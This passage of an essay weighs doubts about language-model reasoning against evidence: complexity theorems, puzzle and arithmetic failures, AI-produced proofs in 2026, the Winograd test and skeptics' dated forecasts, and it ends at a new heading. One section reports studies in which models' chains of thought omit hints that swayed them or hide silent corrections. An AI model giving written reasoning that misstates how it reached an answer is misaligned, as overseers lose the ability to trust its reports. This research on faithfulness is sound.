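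Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this into a general theorem. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of steps that the model writes. TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors:

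TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The left side means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the tape from the tokens it has written. It adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current position, then looks up the symbol the machine wrote the last time it was there. The right side limits the benefit, because a chain of n steps can't solve a problem that needs much more than n² time.

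| Length of the chain of thought | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to n | everything a finite-state machine can do, including parity and the cups |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited | anything a computer can compute |

These results use idealized transformers, but experiments are consistent with them. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on four arithmetic problems, three of them inherently serial, and found that the models could express the right function for those three only with a chain of thought. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a case from 2021 in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6%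 of a set of school math problems when it wrote out its steps, but 5.2% when researchers trained it to give only the answer.

The theorems refute the claim that the transformer architecture rules out step-by-step reasoning. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The case for doubt therefore came to depend on experiments with trained models.

### Multiplication

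In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and it got 59% right. They chose multiplication partly because they could draw its elementary steps as a graph and count how many had to be done in sequence. GPT-4 did worse as this number grew. After they trained GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplication problems, it was almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching parts of a problem to computations from their training and had not learned the general procedure.

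Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so the limits on a single pass do not explain these failures. The models had the capacity to multiply but had not learned to do it in training.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake, it gets through n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% improves that to 90%, but the chance of completing 10,000 steps would still be less than 0.01%. The argument is valid but assumes that mistakes are permanent. People also make mistakes in long calculations, and they get through them by checking their work. The formula does not apply to a model that can go back and correct a wrong step, or write a short program to do the multiplication.

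### How probable is the answer?

Because language models are trained to predict probable text, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected them to be better at producing probable answers than improbable ones, even on tasks where probability should not matter. They also expected the models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found both effects.

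| Task | GPT-4, more probable case | GPT-4, less probable case | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% | the answer |
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% | the answer |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% | the version of the task |
| Encode a message by shifting each letter 13 places | 21% | 11% | the input |

One of their examples compares two equally difficult calculations. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32 to get 622.4. This calculation follows the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is common on the web. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

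This is some of the best work in the skeptical tradition, because McCoy and colleagues derived specific predictions from a theory and then confirmed them. But they did not predict that the errors would persist as models improved. They analyzed only next-word prediction and left out later training, which was much shorter at the time. Reasoning models are trained for far longer on tasks where only the right answer earns a reward, so by the same logic their accuracy should depend less on how probable the answer is. McCoy's group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

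### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple made the best-known criticism of reasoning models in June 2025, in a paper called "The Illusion of Thinking". They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work:

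| Disks | Moves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on puzzles past a certain size. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt did not help. The models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that size. Gary Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the result as further confirmation of his 1998 prediction.

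Critics soon found problems with the design. Apple required the models to list every move, and the list for a Tower of Hanoi with 15 or more disks was longer than the models could output. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model that correctly gave up on one was marked wrong. Critics also pointed out that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, which is how most people would want to solve it for 15.

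The limit on output length does not explain every failure. The models were already failing at ten disks, where the 1,023 moves required would have fit within the limit. So Apple did find a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which could not reliably carry out a simple procedure a thousand times in a row. A person could not do this in their head either, but could with a pencil and enough patience.

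In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the results came from a quirk in how developers trained those models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He added that it would be interesting to repeat the tests. Bubeck works for the company that sells these newer models, but the other researchers the magazine interviewed also accepted that negative findings, especially about small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

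The same caution applies to another 2025 study, from Arizona State University, which found that chains of thought broke down when a problem needed slightly more steps than the training examples. Goedecke, a software engineer who reviewed the study, objects that experiments on small models trained on artificial tasks can't support broad conclusions about reasoning models. His objection is fair, and it also applies to the early SCAN results.

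### From the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes

A month after Apple's paper, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English within the contest's time limits, without a proof checker. The problems are new each year, and many professional mathematicians could not solve them in the time allowed.

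Olympiad problems have known solutions, though, and a good student can find them in hours. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, it did so in one attempt, and Bubeck denied that it had relied on anything beyond its own chain of thought.

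Then, in September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's system proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

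Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build such a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. When they combined the layers, however, the outside force was no longer smooth, so their result did not meet the terms of the prize problem. OpenAI's agents found the missing step, a series that kept the force smooth. A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had just used AI to solve related problems, and there is a dispute over whether OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it.

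The system was therefore extending an existing line of research, as most mathematicians do. Other results of 2026 are harder to describe that way. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper horribly written but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been trying to use.

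The next month Anthropic and then OpenAI, about four hours apart, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

On larger grids, too, the determinant and the permanent differ only in the signs of their terms. The determinant's minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can calculate it quickly even for large grids. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations for a grid with n rows. The conjecture is that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of operations.

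Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k·log n for any k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Both proofs seem to compress the supposed fast method and then use diagonalization, a very old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. Neither follows the research program that mathematicians had developed for a closely related question. In *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, Zhang (2026) quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, from New Scientist, as saying that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

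Aaronson (2026) makes fun of the 2021 paper by Bender and her colleagues in its title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A few days earlier, Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

These proofs require long deductions, new constructions and good judgment about which approaches to pursue. They go far beyond the statistical inference that Fodor and Pylyshyn guessed networks might partly account for. They also contradict the argument about accumulating errors, at least for systems that can check their work. The models still make mistakes in proofs, but checking catches them. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

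The proofs are weaker evidence about reasoning outside mathematics, because people had already stated the question precisely and a program could check whether an answer was right. The models' explanations of their results were also poor. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

### Did scaling do this?

The systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in at least four ways besides size. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to solve problems, the models write for much longer before they answer, they can use tools such as a web browser or a program interpreter, and some work with a proof checker.

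In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it had trained a large pretrained model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. On AIME, a difficult American math contest, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek had it attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The pretrained model was the same throughout, so the gains didn't come from making it larger or pretraining it on more text. But the model also learned to write much longer chains of thought, so the effect of reinforcement learning is hard to separate from that of longer computation.

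Pretraining still mattered a great deal. When DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a much smaller model, the score reached only 47%. Reinforcement learning can reward a good step only if the model sometimes produces one, and a model that learned more in pretraining will do so more often.

Larger pretraining on its own had meanwhile started to disappoint. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. IEEE Spectrum reported that the model's underwhelming performance added to suspicions that scaling was reaching a limit and helped shift attention to having models think for longer. This doesn't prove that there is a plateau, because developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models and so had less reason to test the next hundredfold increase in pretraining.

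The Navier–Stokes proof combined extensive computation, tools and human direction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked together for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, which Bubeck estimated cost several million dollars. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal had thought that running a large transformer for the polynomial number of steps in their strongest theorem would probably be impractical. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's staff steered the effort by assigning different versions of the problem to different groups, moving agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success with a simpler set of equations, and passing useful ideas between groups.

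OpenAI attributes much of the success to a new model, still in training, that was significantly better than GPT-6 Astra, but it does not say how much of the improvement came from pretraining. Lean's role is easier to establish. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean afterward, in another 17 hours, so Lean confirmed the result but did not find it. (Whether systems with proof checkers count as a success for neurosymbolic AI is a separate dispute.)

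How much of this counts as scaling depends partly on the definition. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was a change of method, so under a strict definition these results do not support the strong scaling hypothesis. They fit the weaker hypothesis, that scale also needs the right algorithms, and Brown and colleagues' expectation that pure next-word prediction would reach limits. But the later methods also improved with more computation, and none required people to build in rules of logic, which was Sutton's main point.

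The doubt about reasoning had several versions, and the evidence treats them differently:

| Version of the doubt | Main evidence | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer can't solve long serial problems in one pass | proofs about TC⁰ | probably true |
| It can't solve them even with written steps | chain-of-thought theorems | false |
| Larger pretraining alone will not produce reliable reasoning | GPT-4.5, DeepSeek's pretrained model | not refuted |
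| A network needs a proof checker or other symbolic tools while it reasons | Olympiad golds, unit distance proof | false |
| No system built on a next-word predictor can do original mathematics | Navier–Stokes, Unique Games, VP ≠ VNP | false |

Skeptics can most reasonably claim to have been right about the third version. But it would have been a poor guide to the abilities of AI in 2026, because developers added other kinds of training.

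### Do the written steps show how a model reached its answer?

Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought, which reads like an explanation, really explains a model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints that pointed to wrong answers. *Reasoning for No Reason* recounts that the hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention the hints in their chains of thought. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes other mismatches, including cases where a model makes an error in its written steps and corrects it without saying so before giving its answer.

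Other experiments changed the written steps. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group reported that replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps open reasoning models wrote on math problems had little effect on the answer. In 2024, a team at New York University that included Merrill got models to perform some tasks with rows of dots instead of written steps.

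The dots are consistent with the theorems about chains of thought, because a row of dots is the same for every problem and so can't carry a result from one step to the next. It only lets the network do more computation in parallel, and the problems it can solve this way are still in TC⁰. To follow the cups through thousands of swaps, a model would have to write something that depends on where the cups are, but an arbitrary code would work just as well as English. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought has to be meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to describe their computation faithfully.

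So on a long enough serial problem, at least some of the text has to contribute to the answer, but readers can't assume it does so through its apparent meaning. Many individual steps can still have little effect, as has been found, just as people's working notes contain remarks they could delete without changing the result.

Kambhampati is more skeptical. He suspects that reasoning models mostly do "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching, and that writing out steps helps them the way mumbling to oneself can jog the memory. His hypothesis explains why the models improved most in math and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and reward the right ones. It is harder to reconcile with the strange code in the Unique Games proof, which nobody had written down before. He could reply that the model assembled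 the code from retrieved pieces, but if retrieval can produce a new construction that experts had missed for two decades, it is unclear how it falls short of reasoning.

Bubeck takes the opposite view, that the model reasons as a person would and that anyone can read how it solved the unit distance problem. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private, so outside researchers mostly have to study smaller open models and guess whether the results also hold for the private ones.

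None of this affects whether the proofs are correct, since Lean checks a proof regardless of how a model found it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose study found models solving visual puzzles by superficial shortcuts, accepts that reasoning models work. She worries about uses where no such check exists, because a model that has been right for the wrong reasons may fail without warning when the problem changes.

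## Which doubts were forecasts, and which could no result refute?

The Navier–Stokes proof showed that anyone who said in 2020 that no language model would ever do original mathematics was wrong. It had no bearing on the claim that no language model would ever understand mathematics, which may not have been a prediction. People often moved between these kinds of claims within a single article, which made the argument over scaling hard to settle.

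### Four kinds of claim

Conceptual claims are about what words such as "meaning" apply to. Bender and Koller wrote that language modeling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". By their definitions, a model trained only on text could pass every written test without having learned what any word means.

Impossibility claims rest on mathematics. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) announced a proof that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning any method would need an astronomical amount of time or data. An experiment can't refute a theorem, but it can show that the theorem doesn't describe the systems people build. Proofs about what a transformer can compute in one pass are also of this kind.

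A method claim is a claim that one approach will fail or that another is more promising. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote that representing knowledge explicitly in a formal language "remains the most likely path to success" on their test of understanding. A rival method's success counts only somewhat against this claim, because "most likely" leaves room for another method to succeed. If a claim is that a method will fail "without new ideas", people can also disagree about whether a later improvement, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, was a new idea.

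Claims are easiest to check when they have a date and name a specific task. In December 2024, for example, Chollet warned that ARC-AGI-2 would still challenge o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30%". Readers would be able to check this within months.

The same statement can often be read either as a forecast or as a doubt that no result could refute. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, discusses a passage in *The New York Times* where Chomsky and his co-authors call programs like ChatGPT "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". This could mean that a model will never produce text that looks like moral thinking, which a test could refute, or that such text would not be moral thinking even if a model produced it. Guerzhoy thinks the second reading is more charitable, but it makes the claim useless for predicting what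 models will do.

### From principle to prediction

To get a prediction from a conceptual claim, a skeptic has to add a bridge premise, which connects the disputed property to a task:

1. C: a system of this kind lacks some property, such as meaning or common sense.
2. B: nothing can do this task without that property.
3. So the system will fail at the task.

If the system then succeeds at the task, the claim that it lacks the property (C) and the bridge premise that the task requires the property (B) can't both be true, but logic doesn't determine which is false. Bender and Koller's octopus argument also needed a bridge premise, and they supported it much less than their claim about meaning. Other doubters commonly did the same. The bridge premise often seemed too obvious to need an argument, because people use the property in question to do the task.

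### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The clearest case of a failed bridge is a test that Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2011 as an alternative to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. It uses pairs of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

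"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Any adult can tell, apparently because they know what happens when people put things in containers. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

Levesque and his colleagues designed the pairs to rule out shortcuts. A program that always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun, for example, would be right for one sentence in each pair and wrong for the other. The test includes only one of the two, picked at random, so the program would score 50% on average. The researchers also excluded pairs that a program could solve from word associations. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant and "pregnant" often appears near "women". In another sentence, they replaced a racecar with a delivery truck because racecars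 are known for being fast.

Levesque and colleagues called these questions "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help much in answering them. Words like "given" and "received" appear in very similar contexts, yet swapping one for the other can reverse the answer. In Winograd's example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" to work out which group was meant.

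They were thinking of fairly simple statistics, such as how often two words occur close together. A network that predicts text can pick up far more complex regularities, including what people tend to write about things that don't fit. So their argument was stronger against the statistical methods of 2012 than against statistical methods in general. They allowed for this possibility, writing "so be it" if such methods worked better.

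The test held up for several years. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history. Morgenstern and Gary Marcus are also authors.

| Date | Test | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems, in a contest | 58% |
| 2018 | Winograd problems rewritten as questions about whether one sentence implies another | BERT-based systems no better than always giving the commonest answer |
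| May 2019 | 273 standard Winograd sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | the rewritten problems | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | 273 standard Winograd sentences | 90.1% |

People score about 95%. The way the questions were written caused part of the failure in 2018, since models did much better once researchers turned the problems back into questions about pronouns. The systems that succeeded were language models pretrained on large amounts of text, and some were also trained on problems of the same type.

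### Which premise to give up

The test's proponents responded to the models' success by giving up the premise that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge, rather than concluding that the models had acquired it. Kocijan and colleagues write that this assumption was a mistake and that the models' success went against their "expectations and predictions". They conclude more generally that a machine need not do a task the way people do.

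They had some evidence for this choice. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple associations after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so such associations don't explain a score of 90%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a stronger case in 2021, when they found that existing models performed significantly worse under stricter scoring and with controls for clues in the sentences and for what the models had learned in training. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis didn't cover newer systems that had no special training on such problems.

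Several people had warned that a program might pass without having common sense. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the test without solving the problem of understanding. He was right that programs would pass the test, but less accurate about how. He expected tricks for one narrow problem, whereas the models that passed had learned mostly from general text and were also improving at many other language tasks. In 2012 another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked the test's designers whether a passing score alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. The question was worth asking in advance because the answer would have shown how much they trusted their bridge premise.

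Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a better test of common sense might have a system answer open-ended questions about a long document, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now routinely do both. A skeptic can say that these tasks don't need common sense either, but that gives up another way to test the doubt.

### What a skeptic stands to lose

A made-up example shows when it is reasonable to keep a principle but drop the assumption that links it to a test. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure of the principle that models trained on text have no common sense, and 60% sure of the assumption that the pronoun test requires common sense. The two claims are independent. If both are true, no model trained on text can pass. Otherwise, a model has a 50% chance of passing.

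Bayes' rule gives the skeptic's new confidence in C:

new odds of C = old odds × P(result if C is true) / P(result if C is false)

Before the test, the odds on C are 9 to 1. If C is true, a model can pass only if B is false, so the chance of a pass is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If C is false, the chance is 0.5. A pass therefore lowers the odds on C to 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6 to 1, or 78%. Confidence in B falls much further, from 60% to 13%, because B was the weaker premise. So the test's designers could reasonably keep their view of language models after one surprising pass.

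A second skeptic is also 90% sure of C but has no bridge premise, and thinks a model is equally likely to pass whether or not it has common sense. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, so this skeptic stays 90% sure of C whatever the result.

| Result | First skeptic's confidence in C | Second skeptic's confidence in C |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 90% | 90% |
| A model fails | 94% | 90% |
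| A model passes | 78% | 90% |
| Models pass three different tests | 37% | 90% |

A model's failure supports a skeptic who predicted it. But a skeptic who says that no test could show understanding shouldn't cite a failed test as evidence that models don't understand, because that means counting only the results that suit the claim.

The last row assumes that the first skeptic connects each new test to C with a separate bridge and trusts each bridge at 60%. But after a few bridges fail, anyone should trust the next one less. Later results then count less against C, and the skeptic must also expect fewer failures from models.

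### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her colleagues seemed to offer an argument that needed no bridge premises. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by training it on examples of human behavior. They assume that she has perfect data, that she can use any learning method that exists or ever will, and that a suitable program exists.

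The examples are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. Ingenia draws as many pairs as she likes from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

P(A's behavior in s is human-like) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviors, B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. The fraction is the program's chance of succeeding by picking at random. The extra term, ε(n), can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in n. For example, if 10 of 1,000 behaviors are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. She also needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

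The proof shows that a fast method for this problem would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable:

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the data are strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
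2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors".
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh data and keep the best one.
4. If that program beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. So Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nothing can do that, she has no such method.

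Van Rooij and colleagues call current AI systems decoys and conclude that any system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad human capacity such as language.

The problem is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D has two meanings in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behavior. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently, including bits scrambled by a cryptographic function. Ingenia's method might work on human behavior but fail on scrambled bits, and then it wouldn't help solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof rules out only a method that can learn anything at all, which computer scientists already knew was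 unlikely to exist.

Human behavior has structure that a learner with a suitable inductive bias can exploit. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy notes that the proof would work equally well if "human-like AI" were replaced by "recognizing the photos in ImageNet", a standard image collection, yet networks have classified those photos successfully since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

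Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's problem easier than the real one by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution. They say that her problem is the easier one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Because of the second change, their result doesn't set a minimum difficulty for learning from people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior can be learned. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behavior precisely and show that its particular structure is hard to learn, and he sees fundamental barriers to both.

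A worst-case result may imply little about practice, as an older theorem shows. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, and so presumably intractable in general. This does not make every practical training problem hard, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, and engineers now train networks with billions of parameters.

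Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. For text, this is hard to believe, given GPT-3's 86% on LAMBADA, where random guessing would almost never find the missing word. They could reply that these situations are too simple and that performance must collapse as n grows, but their theorem doesn't specify an n at which this will happen, so no finite test could contradict it. They also write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If they take every success to mean that the test was too easy, then no result can refute their proof either.

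Guerzhoy also objects more generally to proofs of this kind. Evolution is a physical process that produced creatures that talk. If no physical process could feasibly do this, then either life on Earth was almost unbelievably lucky or an unproven assumption behind such proofs, such as P ≠ NP, is false. A less drastic explanation is that producing minds is not one of the hard cases the theorems describe.

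### Failures of models that were already out of date

Skeptics who relied on experiments had a different problem, since better models often existed by the time readers learned of a failure. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language researchers, in trying to avoid hype, were making false claims about what their best systems couldn't do.

His main example was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who fooled reading-comprehension systems by automatically adding text to the passages. The best system they tested scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77, with roughly half the errors. Yet in 2020 Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

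Bowman also randomly sampled ten of the papers analyzing pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT. This delay could hide large improvements. On a version of the Winograd test, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who combined the latest successes with the latest published failures would have been comparing different generations of models without knowing it.

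The design of some tests also exaggerated failure. Researchers sometimes build a test entirely from questions that a particular model has answered wrongly. That model scores zero however good it is, and similar models do badly too. Bowman found papers that presented such scores as measurements of ability. One was the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, which cited such results as evidence that language models don't understand language.

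He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should specify what kind of model failed, whether much better ones exist and whether the test was designed to trick it. He didn't ask the same of people reporting successes, because developers usually make sure a new model keeps the old one's abilities while they try to fix its failures. Some researchers still rely on results from older models, as Goodale and Mascarenhas did in June 2026 with a 2023 GPT-4 score.

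Bowman considered Bender and Koller's central argument sound under some common definitions of meaning, but he objected to researchers citing it as evidence that particular models would perform badly, or that a better training technique could fix the problem. The argument yields no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language.

He also worried about the practical effects. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to researchers who say the system understands nothing, even when they are right that it is biased. And people who underestimate today's systems will be badly prepared for more powerful ones.

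### What a forecast needs

A forecast needs a task, a threshold, a date and a probability before anyone can score it. Levesque and his colleagues could have given a 90% chance that no program would get more than 90% of the 273 standard sentences right before 2020. A program reached 90.1% in November 2019, so that forecast would have missed by a few weeks and a tenth of a percentage point. With a deadline one year earlier, it would have been right. They gave no deadline, so nobody can say whether their doubt was a good guide to the 2010s.

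The probability matters because it distinguishes a guess from a conviction. A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. If a program reached the threshold, someone who had been 90% sure that none would do so would score 0.81, while someone who had been 60% sure would score 0.36. A single score means little, but scores over many questions show whether a person's confidence is justified.

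Skeptics rarely supplied all four parts. Chollet's prediction about o3 lacked only a probability, because "potentially" could mean almost anything. Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals" had no date, but a single successful model could still refute it. A claim that something will never happen can be refuted this way but never confirmed, because it has no deadline.

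Many claims in favor of scaling were just as vague. Branwen's scaling hypothesis, for example, didn't specify which abilities would appear at what size. If a model fails at something, a supporter can say that the next one will manage it, and no result can refute this any more than it can refute the claim that a successful model doesn't really understand. The scaling laws gave numerical predictions only for the loss, and Bowman listed better forecasts of actual abilities among the things the field still needed.

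Optimists were making vague predictions long before neural networks took over. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines would handle the full range of problems that people do "in a visible future". Alan Turing had been more specific in 1950. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He didn't say how likely this was, but the prediction was otherwise clear enough to check, and no program had fulfilled it by 2000.

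## How did the skeptics' dated predictions and bets turn out?

A few skeptics made predictions that others could check, and some bet money on them. Most of the predictions came from Gary Marcus. The others in the table are from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and a blog reader known as Vitor.

| Date | Prediction | Theoretical reason | Outcome by December 2026 | Time to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
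| January 2022 | LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it is on | text leaves out basic physics | wrong | about a year |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning may already be near its limits | networks match patterns and lack symbols | wrong about the timing, partly right about pretraining | one to three years |
| May 2022 | Marcus: AI will manage at most two of five tasks in 2029 | rare cases defeat systems that rely on data | open | due in 2029 |
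| June 2022 | Vitor: image models will not get three of five complex pictures right by June 2025 | they have no model of the world | wrong | three years |
| June 2022 | Marcus: a day's testing will turn up many reasoning failures in GPT-4 | the same | right, but his opponent agreed | nine months |
| December 2022 | Marcus: GPT-4 will have seven failings | the same | mostly right about GPT-4 | from three months |
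| December 2024 | Marcus: AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | none stated in the bet | open | due at the end of 2027 |

### An object on a table

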